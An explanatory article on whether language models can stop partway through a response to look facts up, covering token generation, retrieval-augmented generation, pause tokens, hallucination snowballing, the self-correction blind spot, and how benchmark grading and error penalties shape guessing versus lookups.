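# Whether language models can learn to pause and consult outside sources while responding

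## How a response is generated and where a lookup can interrupt it

A mid-response lookup is a request that a language model makes to an outside source, such as a search engine or a database, partway through its response to a user. Language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, write one small piece of text at a time, and by default they continue past a doubtful claim without checking it. Some researchers try to interrupt this process with separate software that monitors the model for signs of uncertainty and halts it. Others train the model to request a source itself.

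### The loop

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces the next token. At the start of a response, it contains the user's message and any instructions from the developer. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model produces each token. The model represents each of the K tokens in the context as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, where each token's vector can draw on the vectors of the tokens before it. From the last token's vector in the top layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the context, which now has K + 1 tokens, and repeats the process.

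Written out, the probability of a response y to a message x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens. If y₂ is a mistake, y₃ and every later token still depend on it, and the loop never goes back to change it.

The software stores each earlier token's intermediate results, known as keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Each step reads the whole cache and adds one new entry per layer, as Li, Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*. The cache saves computation but uses considerable memory.

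Many current models write both a reasoning trace, which is text generated to work on the problem, and a visible answer for the user. Some models alternate between the two. The same loop generates both, but which one the model is writing matters a great deal for lookups.

### Fetching documents before answering

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. This knowledge stops at the date of the training data and is patchy for obscure subjects. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system compared the user's question with 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia and added the best matches to the question. A model with 400 million parameters then wrote the answer from both. On Natural Questions, a standard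 set of factual questions, the system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best model using parametric knowledge alone, which had 11 billion parameters. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still got 11.8% of those questions right by drawing on its weights.

One version of the system ran a single search on the user's question before writing the first token of its answer. It could rely on a different passage for each token, but all the passages came from that search, so it did not look anything up while writing.

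For a short factual question, one search at the start is often enough. Su, Ai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this approach assumes the search can collect everything the answer will need. In a long answer, or one that takes several steps of reasoning, the model runs into sub-questions that the user never asked. They use the term "dynamic RAG" for systems that decide during generation when to retrieve and what to ask for.

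### A lookup in five steps

Suppose a user asks about the Velmar Bridge, an invented bridge that opened in 1931. The model has written "The Velmar Bridge is a steel suspension bridge. It opened in 1934". The wrong year is now in the context, and the model is about to produce the next token. A successful lookup from this point has five steps.

1. Notice the doubtful claim. Something has to single out "1934" from the tokens around it. The model can do this by writing a special token that signals a need for outside knowledge, or separate software can monitor the model and react, for instance, to a low probability on the year. The rule or signal that decides whether to stop is the trigger.
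2. Stop. Left alone, the loop samples another token. It halts if the model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises as a request to run a tool, or if the software simply declines to take the next step.
3. Form a query. The sentence "It opened in 1934" would make a poor one, since it doesn't name the bridge. A useful query has to pull "Velmar Bridge" out of the previous sentence and ask about the opening year.
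4. Read the result. The software places the retrieved text in the context, and the model processes it like any other tokens.
5. Continue or revise. Had the source agreed with 1934, the model could have picked up where it left off. It doesn't agree, so either the software removes the wrong year and generation restarts from before it, or the model writes a correction further on.

If any one of these steps fails, the error remains. The model might stop, search, read a page that plainly gives 1931, and then carry on as if the bridge had opened in 1934. Su and colleagues note that models use text in the context less effectively and less reliably than their parametric knowledge, especially when the two conflict.

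It also matters when the trigger fires. If it fires just before the year, at "It opened in", there is no error to repair, but two sentences later the error may have spread. If the model has already written that the bridge was 30 years old when engineers replaced its deck in 1964, correcting the opening year still leaves that age wrong.

### Three places for a lookup

A system can consult a source before the response begins, or it can make a mid-response lookup, either in the reasoning trace or in the visible answer.

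A search run before the response begins is usually based only on the user's message. According to OpenAI, in web search without reasoning, the model sends the user's query to the search tool and passes along the results, with no planning in between. One of OpenAI's developer interfaces always searches before responding. Searching first would probably be enough for a user who asks when the Velmar Bridge opened, but probably not for one who asks for a weekend itinerary in the region, because the bridge only comes up once the model has started writing.

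While writing its reasoning trace, the model can search based on what it has written so far. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) expresses retrieval before the response as k = R(q, D), where R is the retriever, q is the user's question, D is the collection of documents and k is the text that comes back. A search agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching, retrieves many times, with kᵢ = R(sqᵢ, D), where sqᵢ is a query the model wrote as part of its i-th reasoning step. Each query can depend on every earlier result. OpenAI says its reasoning models can refine their searches as they read, so it recommends them for questions that need several sources, but it warns that such requests might take several minutes.

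An error in the reasoning trace is also easy to fix. If the model writes 1934 there, then searches and finds 1931, the wrong year stays in the context, but the model hasn't started the visible answer yet and can write 1931 in it.

A lookup inside the visible answer happens after the user has begun to receive text. Commercial systems already do this in a limited sense. The sample response in Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation opens with a sentence announcing a search for Claude Shannon's date of birth. The text pauses during the search, then resumes with a sentence giving the date and a citation. But the text before the search makes no factual claim, so it contains nothing to check or repair. According to the documentation, Claude decides when to search based on the prompt. It searches for prices, recent news and other things that change, and answers from existing knowledge on established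 facts. The opening year of an old bridge looks like an established fact, so on that guidance the model would answer directly. The documentation describes no check on a claim that the model has already written.

### Why the visible answer is the hardest place

Chat systems stream their answers, sending tokens to the user as the model generates them, so the user may have already read an error by the time a lookup reveals it.

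How likely this is depends on how fast the model generates text and how fast the user reads it. *TokenFlow* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured generation at about 30 tokens per second on a widely used serving system, and *DiSCo* (2025) gives a reading speed of 4 to 5 tokens per second for people aged 25 to 44. At 5 tokens per second, the reader reaches token n of the answer n/5 seconds after the text starts. The model generates it at n/30 seconds, so the gap is n/6 seconds. The wrong year in the bridge example comes about 18 tokens in, which gives the system roughly three seconds to notice the error, search, read the result and correct the text. At token 300 it would have 50 seconds. These figures are optimistic. *TokenFlow* also cites research in which readers experienced interruptions once generation fell below 12 tokens per second. If people read at that rate, the gap shrinks to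 n/20 seconds, which is under one second for the bridge example and 15 seconds at token 300. People also skim, and may well look straight at a date.

Unread text is usually already on the screen, so the user could see any change to it. An interface could instead hold text back until the reader is ready for it, as TokenFlow does with a buffer on the user's side. Chen and colleagues use the time this frees to suspend one user's generation while the server works on another's. In principle, the same buffer could also hide the delay from a lookup or let the software change a date from 1934 to 1931 before the user saw it.

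If the user has already read the wrong year, a correction may only partly undo its influence, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read a fictitious news report that blames the closure of a waterworks on a company dumping toxic chemicals. The report later withdraws the accusation, but participants continue to agree with it. According to the research reviewed in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, corrections usually help but often don't return people to what they would have thought had they never read the false claim. It's unclear how far this applies to an AI system's answers. The experiments concern the causes of dramatic events, which readers use to make sense of a whole story, and the opening year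 of a bridge matters much less to a reader. A wrong diagnosis or legal deadline would be a closer match.

### Pausing to compute

Another line of research on making language models pause gives the model more computation before the next token but no outside information. It is easy to confuse with research on lookups because the vocabulary is similar.

A language model with K tokens in its context computes exactly K vectors per layer before it produces the next token. This limit seemed arbitrary to Goyal and colleagues, so they added a meaningless pause token to the vocabulary, appended 10 or 50 copies of it to the user's input, and ignored the model's output until the last copy. With M pause tokens, the model computes K + M vectors per layer before it starts to answer. A model with 1 billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where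 the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on grade-school maths problems. These gains depended on using pause tokens throughout training. When the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning, the short final stage of training on a particular task, the results were mixed, and adding full stops as filler to an ordinary model's input had no effect.

In that design the number of pauses is fixed in advance. Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, let the model choose. At each step it can output a "don't know" token, which postpones its answer until after another pause token. Take the simplest case, with a single pause available. Let d be the probability that the model outputs "don't know", t₁ its probability of predicting the correct token straight away, and t₂ its probability of doing so after the pause. Training pushes up the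 quantity

(1 − d) × t₁ + d × t₂

so a higher d pays off only where t₂ is greater than t₁, which is to say where waiting helps.

Galashov and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model with up to three pauses per token. On grade-school maths it scored 53.9%, against 53.2% with the same pauses under the older training method and 47.6% with no pauses. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the figures were 54.0%, 52.7% and 49.2%. On both tests, most of the improvement came from having pauses, and a smaller part from letting the model decide when to use them. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised maths scores by up to 6 points in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They argue that pause tokens in the training data help mainly by protecting what the model learned earlier from being overwritten, so extra computation may not fully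 explain such gains.

None of this supplies a fact that the model's weights don't contain. If the weights do contain the year 1931 but the model needs more processing to retrieve it, a pause might help, and Goyal and colleagues did see gains on two tests of factual recall. Galashov and colleagues interpret the uncertainty behind the "don't know" token as computation the model has yet to do, so the token doesn't necessarily mean that a fact is missing. In a sample passage they show, the model requests long pauses after words such as "traditional" but doesn't slow down when predicting a string of digits. A year is also a string of digits, so a trigger for lookups would need to work in the kind of place where this model didn't slow down.

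## Why models continue past errors they could catch

The model in the bridge example wrote "1934" and continued. It may have lacked the information to get the year right, but researchers have found that models often build on a false statement that they reject when asked about it separately. How often this happens affects how many errors require a lookup, because a model may need only a prompt to recheck an error it can already recognise, but it needs outside information for one it can't.

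### Hallucination snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the correct answer was always no. Those in the third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, and the correct answer was again always no.

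Both models answered first and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrote "Yes" or "No" as its first token 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. A model can't reliably test whether a large number is prime in the computation behind a single token (strictly, this holds for large enough numbers and if standard conjectures in complexity theory are true), so the first token was often little better than a guess. That token stayed in the context, and the model wrote an explanation to fit it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

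ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, averaged over the three sets. Zhang and colleagues took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers call this hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

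These averages cover a wide range. ChatGPT caught 97% of its mistakes about flights but only 37% of its false factorisations. The right verdict on a false claim was also always "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised the scores. This is a real concern for the questions about primes, where GPT-4 had wrongly answered "no" to most of the original questions, but less so for those about flights, where both models had wrongly answered "yes" more than 80% of the time.

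Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the error rates to 9% and 4%. Much of the problem therefore lay in answering before reasoning. The prompt didn't stop the snowballing, though. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining mistakes, 55 contained a false claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately.

Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones show a similar effect in long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested open models with their reasoning traces switched off, split their answers into separate claims, and had Claude check each one by web search. The measure of snowballing is a ratio:

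P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

Models were more likely to make an unsupported claim after an unsupported one than after a supported one. The ratio between the two rates rose from 1.08 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. After a supported claim, the larger model's next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the larger model's rate rose to roughly 50%.

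Some of this pattern may only reflect that hard facts come in clusters. Chakrabarti addressed part of that problem by limiting the comparison to answers containing both kinds of claim. Chakrabarti also tested software that adjusted a model's probabilities where they diverged sharply from a stronger model's, to reduce the spread of disagreement. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. The method requires running the stronger model at every step, so it is more evidence about the cause than a practical fix.

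In these experiments, the model's own uncertainty rose at the first unsupported claim and then halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. This timing makes a trigger harder to design, because once the model has written "1934", the text that follows can show no sign of uncertainty.

The first error doesn't always come from missing knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in a substantial share of the false answers from models trained to follow instructions, the model had given the right answer a non-trivial probability. That share rose with model size.

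### The same error in two places

Zhang and colleagues changed two things at once by moving to a new session and asking about one narrow claim. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) kept the wording of the error fixed and changed only its position. In one example, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the false statement "The answer is 3." appears either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continues. The model corrects the error when it is in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when the error is in its own response.

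Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

where P(correct) is the fraction of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. On grade-school maths, Claude Sonnet 4 got there 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974 = 0.328, or 32.8%. A value of zero would mean that the position made no difference.

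The three test sets were 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder maths solutions with mistakes that language models had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answered without a reasoning trace. On logic and object-tracking puzzles, four of these models had an average blind spot of 62.8%. One of the four, Qwen3-14B, tracked shuffled objects correctly 99.6% of the time when the error was the user's, but 9.6% of the time when the error was in its own turn.

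The 64.5% figure is a relative loss, not the share of errors that models miss, so it can be large even when a model corrected few errors to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89% on the harder maths because its correction rate fell from 18.1% to 2.0%. It couldn't fix most of those errors in either position.

Few companies let outsiders write the start of a closed model's response, so Tsui tested only two closed models, both now old. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 did worst on the trivial questions, where it fixed 99.7% of errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn, a gap that difficulty can't explain. Haiku showed the opposite pattern, with a blind spot of 15.7% on the trivial questions and 78.9% on the harder maths.

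Tsui acknowledges that the comparison can't separate who wrote the error from where it appears in the conversation. A wrong answer in a user's message invites a reply in a new turn, whereas a model that has just stated its own answer may simply have finished. Either way, the practical problem for mid-response lookups is the same, because models correct errors least when they are partway through their own answer.

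### What the training data leaves out

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In five common collections, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". The median example contained none, and the 95th percentile was one. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, and the count included everyday words such as "But", so the raw numbers exaggerate the contrast. Still, a median of zero suggests that the five common collections contain very few answers that change course. People who write example answers tend to polish them, and human raters prefer polished answers. Grading that rewards guesses over admissions of ignorance may add to the problem.

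To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from a collection with many corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average.

| Test set | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| Grade-school maths | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
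| Harder maths | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

Most of this is real improvement, but on the first two sets the model also got worse at fixing errors in the user's message, which alone makes the blind spot look smaller. Over 98% of the traces came from subjects other than maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

A developer may not be able to teach the same habit more cheaply by writing mistakes into training data. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four deliberate mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. One model flagged 94% of the inserted Sudoku mistakes but only 8% of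 the mistakes that the same base model makes without this training. On multiplication, another model's rate fell from 83% for inserted mistakes to 20% for natural ones.

The inserted mistakes were fairly realistic. For multiplication, the program that generated them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural mistakes. The more likely problem is that a model makes natural mistakes where its own best calculation is wrong, so recalculating gives the same result. In the most successful case, the model flagged 78% of natural multiplication mistakes but fixed only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. This is some reason for caution about Tsui's 76.0%, since that test also used errors the model hadn't made itself. However, Tsui's training traces came from reasoning models working through problems, which may teach more than a stock phrase and a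 corrected line.

### Making the model look again

If models can correct their errors but don't use that ability, a small cue might be enough to trigger it. Tsui added the word "Wait" directly after the error in the model's turn, with no extra training. On grade-school maths, average accuracy across the 14 models rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's message. Adding "But" instead raised it to 61.1%. Over all three sets, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

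These experiments put "Wait" where an error was known to be. A working system would have to find the error itself, which is the first of the five steps in a lookup, or add "Wait" after every claim and risk making the model abandon correct ones. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models asked to correct themselves without outside feedback sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. It proposes having the model review its answer in a separate session, where the answer appears as outside material, but doesn't measure whether this removes the blind spot.

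Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer. For each of N errors, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error in both positions and averaged the difference:

d = (1/N) × Σ (h_model − h_user)

Here h_model and h_user are the activations when the error is in the model's turn and in the user's message. Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of d moves the model towards the state it would be in if the user had written the error. On grade-school maths, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random direction of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The direction came from the maths problems but also worked on the trivial questions, where accuracy rose from 13.6% to 48.6%, then fell to 27.3% when a larger multiple was subtracted.

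The model's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error, but it isn't the whole explanation. Even the strongest push along this direction recovered only about half of Llama's gap on grade-school maths. "Wait" had a large effect but barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn in early training, from ordinary text, that reconsideration tends to follow such words.

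### Errors that models make themselves

All the headline figures above come from errors that someone placed in the model's turn. To see how far those figures apply to models' own errors, Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each one to the same model in a user's message. The blind-spot formula doesn't work here because the selection includes only errors that the model failed to fix, so its accuracy in its own turn is zero by construction. When the errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of error.

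Factual errors are the closest to the bridge example. Llama-3.1-8B caught 10.8% of 130 such errors and Qwen2.5-7B caught 5.3% of 76, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Excluding the olympiad-level problems from one of the maths collections raised the figures for that collection only to 10.5–12.5%.

The model may lack the knowledge to correct the other 90% or so of errors, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it even when the error is in a user's message. Tsui therefore treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors the model could have caught.

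This result differs from the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues found mostly because the studies gave the model different tasks. In the snowballing experiments, the model judged one isolated claim, and the researchers had picked questions that produce easily checked claims. Tsui gave the model a wrong answer and required the right one. Rejecting 13 × 745 = 9677 is much easier than finding the flaw in a page of algebra and finishing the problem. Neither study estimates how often models in everyday use could catch their own errors, but the comparison suggests that a check should focus on one isolated claim.

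Like pause tokens, reconsidering adds no facts. If the weights hold nothing about the Velmar Bridge, a model that writes "Wait" can only guess again, perhaps 1936, and the new guess will look like a considered correction. At best the model might withdraw the date, but it would need a source to find the right one.

This limit may matter more as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models fixed their own errors without outside help at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that strong models no longer make the shallow errors that a second look can fix, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. This is still a hypothesis based on a handful of models. Models can also register a need for a tool and still not call it, so recognising the limit doesn't guarantee a lookup.

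### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a mathematical theory of the blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026). They write the model's internal state at step t as a vector hₜ and study how a small disturbance in it changes as generation continues. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes this change over one step. The product of these matrices over all T steps, F, turns a disturbance δ at the start into Fδ at the end.

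The theory depends on the spectral radius ρ of F, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues (the factors by which F stretches or shrinks certain directions). Applying F repeatedly shrinks every disturbance towards zero if ρ is below 1, but makes some disturbances grow if ρ is above 1. The main theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

The part about shrinking and growing is standard linear algebra. The link to self-correction rests on assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

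- The proof assumes that a model can't detect an error whose disturbance persists. A larger disturbance might just as easily be more noticeable.
- It treats an error in the user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's turn as a disturbance to the internal state. In Tsui's benchmark, both are inserted text.
- It assumes that each step's state equals the previous step's state plus an update. In the transformer models that Tsui tested, this relation holds from one layer to the next. A new token draws on earlier tokens through their stored keys and values.

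A second theorem concerns correction markers such as "Wait". It states that a marker works when κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where κ is the relative size of the change the marker makes to the internal state. However, the derivation gives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold. In addition, when ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous in that range, but their first theorem places the blind spot there. They explain Tsui's "Wait" result using ρ = 0.95, a value at which the first theorem predicts no blind spot for the marker to correct.

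They estimate a higher ρ for models with larger blind spots: 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventionally trained text models with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. The two pairs differ in many other ways, so the lower ρ may be a by-product of reasoning training and not the cause of better correction. The paper's blind spot figures are also inconsistent. It gives 64.5% as the four models' blind spot without any intervention, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, but the four individual rates average 36%. The theory is best read as a conjecture that someone could test by measuring ρ in many more models.

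### How far reasoning models escape

Reasoning models train on text full of corrections, and they have little or no blind spot on Tsui's benchmark. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.6% of the grade-school problems when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% when the error was in the user's message, so its blind spot was slightly negative.

Qwen3-14B is the most informative case because the same weights can run with or without a reasoning trace. With an error in its own turn, it averaged 84.3% in thinking mode and 11.7% in non-thinking mode. Adding "Wait" in non-thinking mode raised its average to 86.8%. The model can clearly correct itself with these weights, but whether it does depends on the mode. In non-thinking mode it writes its visible answer directly, so a reasoning model might correct itself freely in its trace and still continue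 past an error in the answer the user reads. Tsui's experiments don't test this directly.

The advantage is more uneven outside this benchmark. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary instruction-following models. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, the thinking models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of the ordinary models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the thinking models made more logical failures (51.1% against 41.4%) but recovered from them much more often. The ordinary models recovered better on LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classifies as pattern matching.

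In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started a model's reasoning trace with unhelpful reasoning it had not written, such as a wrong solution or work on an unrelated question, and let the model continue. Large models could tell almost perfectly that the unrelated reasoning was irrelevant when asked directly, but they mostly followed it when it appeared in their own trace. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%, and larger models coped less well than smaller ones with short irrelevant openings.

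Instructing the models to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference. Appending "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and after reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, but even then accuracy reached at most about half of what the models scored when they started from scratch. Tsui found a much stronger effect for "Wait". One likely reason is that Tsui's simpler tests required correcting only a single error, while many of these models had to abandon a whole line of argument, often one that had already reached a final answer.

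Yang and colleagues also read 30 of the largest model's failures after short irrelevant openings. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but it re-examined only steps within the irrelevant problem and never detected that it was answering the wrong question. A lookup triggered at those points would have checked a detail of the wrong problem.

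## When a lookup is worth its cost

A model that detects a doubtful claim can write its best guess, look the claim up, or abstain by leaving the claim out or writing that it doesn't know. A lookup takes time, usually costs money and sometimes makes the answer worse, so the best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Guess, abstain or look up

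Score a correct answer 1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention 0. With L = 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. The model is right with probability p if it answers unaided, and with probability s after a lookup that costs c. The cost is on the same scale as the scores, so c = 0.1 means that the user would give up a tenth of the value of a correct answer to avoid the delay and expense. The expected scores are:

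- guess: p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L
- look up: s(1 + L) − L − c
- abstain: 0

The lookup beats the guess when s(1 + L) − L − c is greater than p(1 + L) − L. The −L terms cancel, and dividing by 1 + L gives

p < s − c/(1 + L)

Suppose s = 0.9 and c = 0.1. With no penalty for mistakes (L = 0), the threshold is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model should look up any claim it is less than 80% likely to get right. With L = 3, the threshold rises to 0.9 − 0.1/4 = 0.875, because mistakes are penalized more heavily while c stays the same.

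Abstaining sets two more thresholds. A guess beats it when p > L/(1 + L), and a lookup beats it when s > (L + c)/(1 + L). For the same values of s and c:

| Penalty L | A guess beats abstaining when | A lookup beats a guess when | Expected score of a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p > 0 | p < 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | p > 0.5 | p < 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 3 | p > 0.75 | p < 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 9 | p > 0.9 | p < 0.89 | −0.1 |

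At L = 9, a lookup that is right 90% of the time scores worse than abstaining, so the model should abstain unless it is more than 90% sure of its own answer. This assumes the model must answer after the lookup. If it could recognise the 10% of lookups that fail and abstain on those, a lookup would score s − c = 0.8 at any penalty. At L = 9, that would beat a guess for any p below 0.98.

In the bridge example, suppose the model gets the opening years of obscure bridges right 60% of the time. At L = 3, it would score −0.6 by guessing, 0 by abstaining and 0.5 by looking the year up. The cost c also depends on where the lookup happens. A search in the middle of the visible answer interrupts the user's reading, so c is probably higher there than in the reasoning trace, and a minor date might not justify the interruption.

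The model has to act on an estimate of p, and overestimating and underestimating it don't lower the score equally. Take L = 3 again. A model that is right half the time but overestimates p enough to guess will score −1 on average, when a lookup would have scored 0.5. A model that is right 95% of the time but underestimates p enough to look the claim up will score 0.5, when a guess would have scored 0.8 on average. Overconfidence lowers the score by 1.5 here, and underconfidence by only 0.3.

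The value of s also varies from claim to claim, so looking up nearly everything may not be the best policy. If searching makes the model less accurate on things it already knows, s is below p for those claims, and looking them up is a mistake even if it takes no time or compute.

### How grading rewards guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess partly because developers optimise for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". In the notation above, L = 0, so a guess scores p on average and an abstention scores 0, which makes guessing better even with a 1% chance of being right. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

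"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models that are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher under right-or-wrong grading, which gives no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

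Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. Their analysis of pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, predicts that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the resulting model will make up at least 20% of birthdays. The opening year of a bridge mentioned on only one web page would be a similar kind of fact.

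"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score exactly when the model is more than t confident. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 gives 9.

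Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI researchers have applied it. First, they want each test to state the penalty in its instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best at some values and a bold one at others, but if it is stated, a single model can adjust and score best at every value. Second, they want to add stated penalties to the established tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would do little if all the prominent tests still rewarded guessing.

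### Grading and missing lookups

Right-or-wrong grading punishes a model for expressing doubt, but not for a lookup that improves its answer. With L = 0 and free searches, a lookup beats a guess whenever s is greater than p, so training a model to score well on such a test should make it search more. The calculation therefore doesn't support the conclusion that this grading also explains why models don't look things up.

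Adding a penalty L for mistakes raises the lookup threshold from s − c to s − c/(1 + L), an increase of cL/(1 + L), which is always smaller than c. In the worked example, raising L from 0 to 3 raises the lookup threshold by 0.075 and the threshold between guessing and abstaining by 0.75. Confidence targets should therefore produce many more admissions of ignorance but only slightly more lookups, and no more where lookups are free.

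Right-or-wrong grading can therefore explain missing lookups only when the model has no search tool, or when using one takes substantial resources or is penalised. The first case may matter most, since many tests of knowledge provide no search tool. A model could learn to guess under those conditions and keep guessing when it does have a tool. This is plausible, but the argument about grading doesn't show that the habit would carry over.

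Kalai and colleagues make a narrower claim about search. They say their result also applies to models with retrieval, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing over admitting ignorance when a search doesn't give a confident answer. So the grading does affect lookups at one point, after the result comes back. They add that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

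### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The current version dates from October 2026 and, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 questions, which models answer without search or other tools. The main score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions. This means L = 1, so a model maximising its score should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

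The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, not among all its answers. A model that got 95% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the other 5% would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

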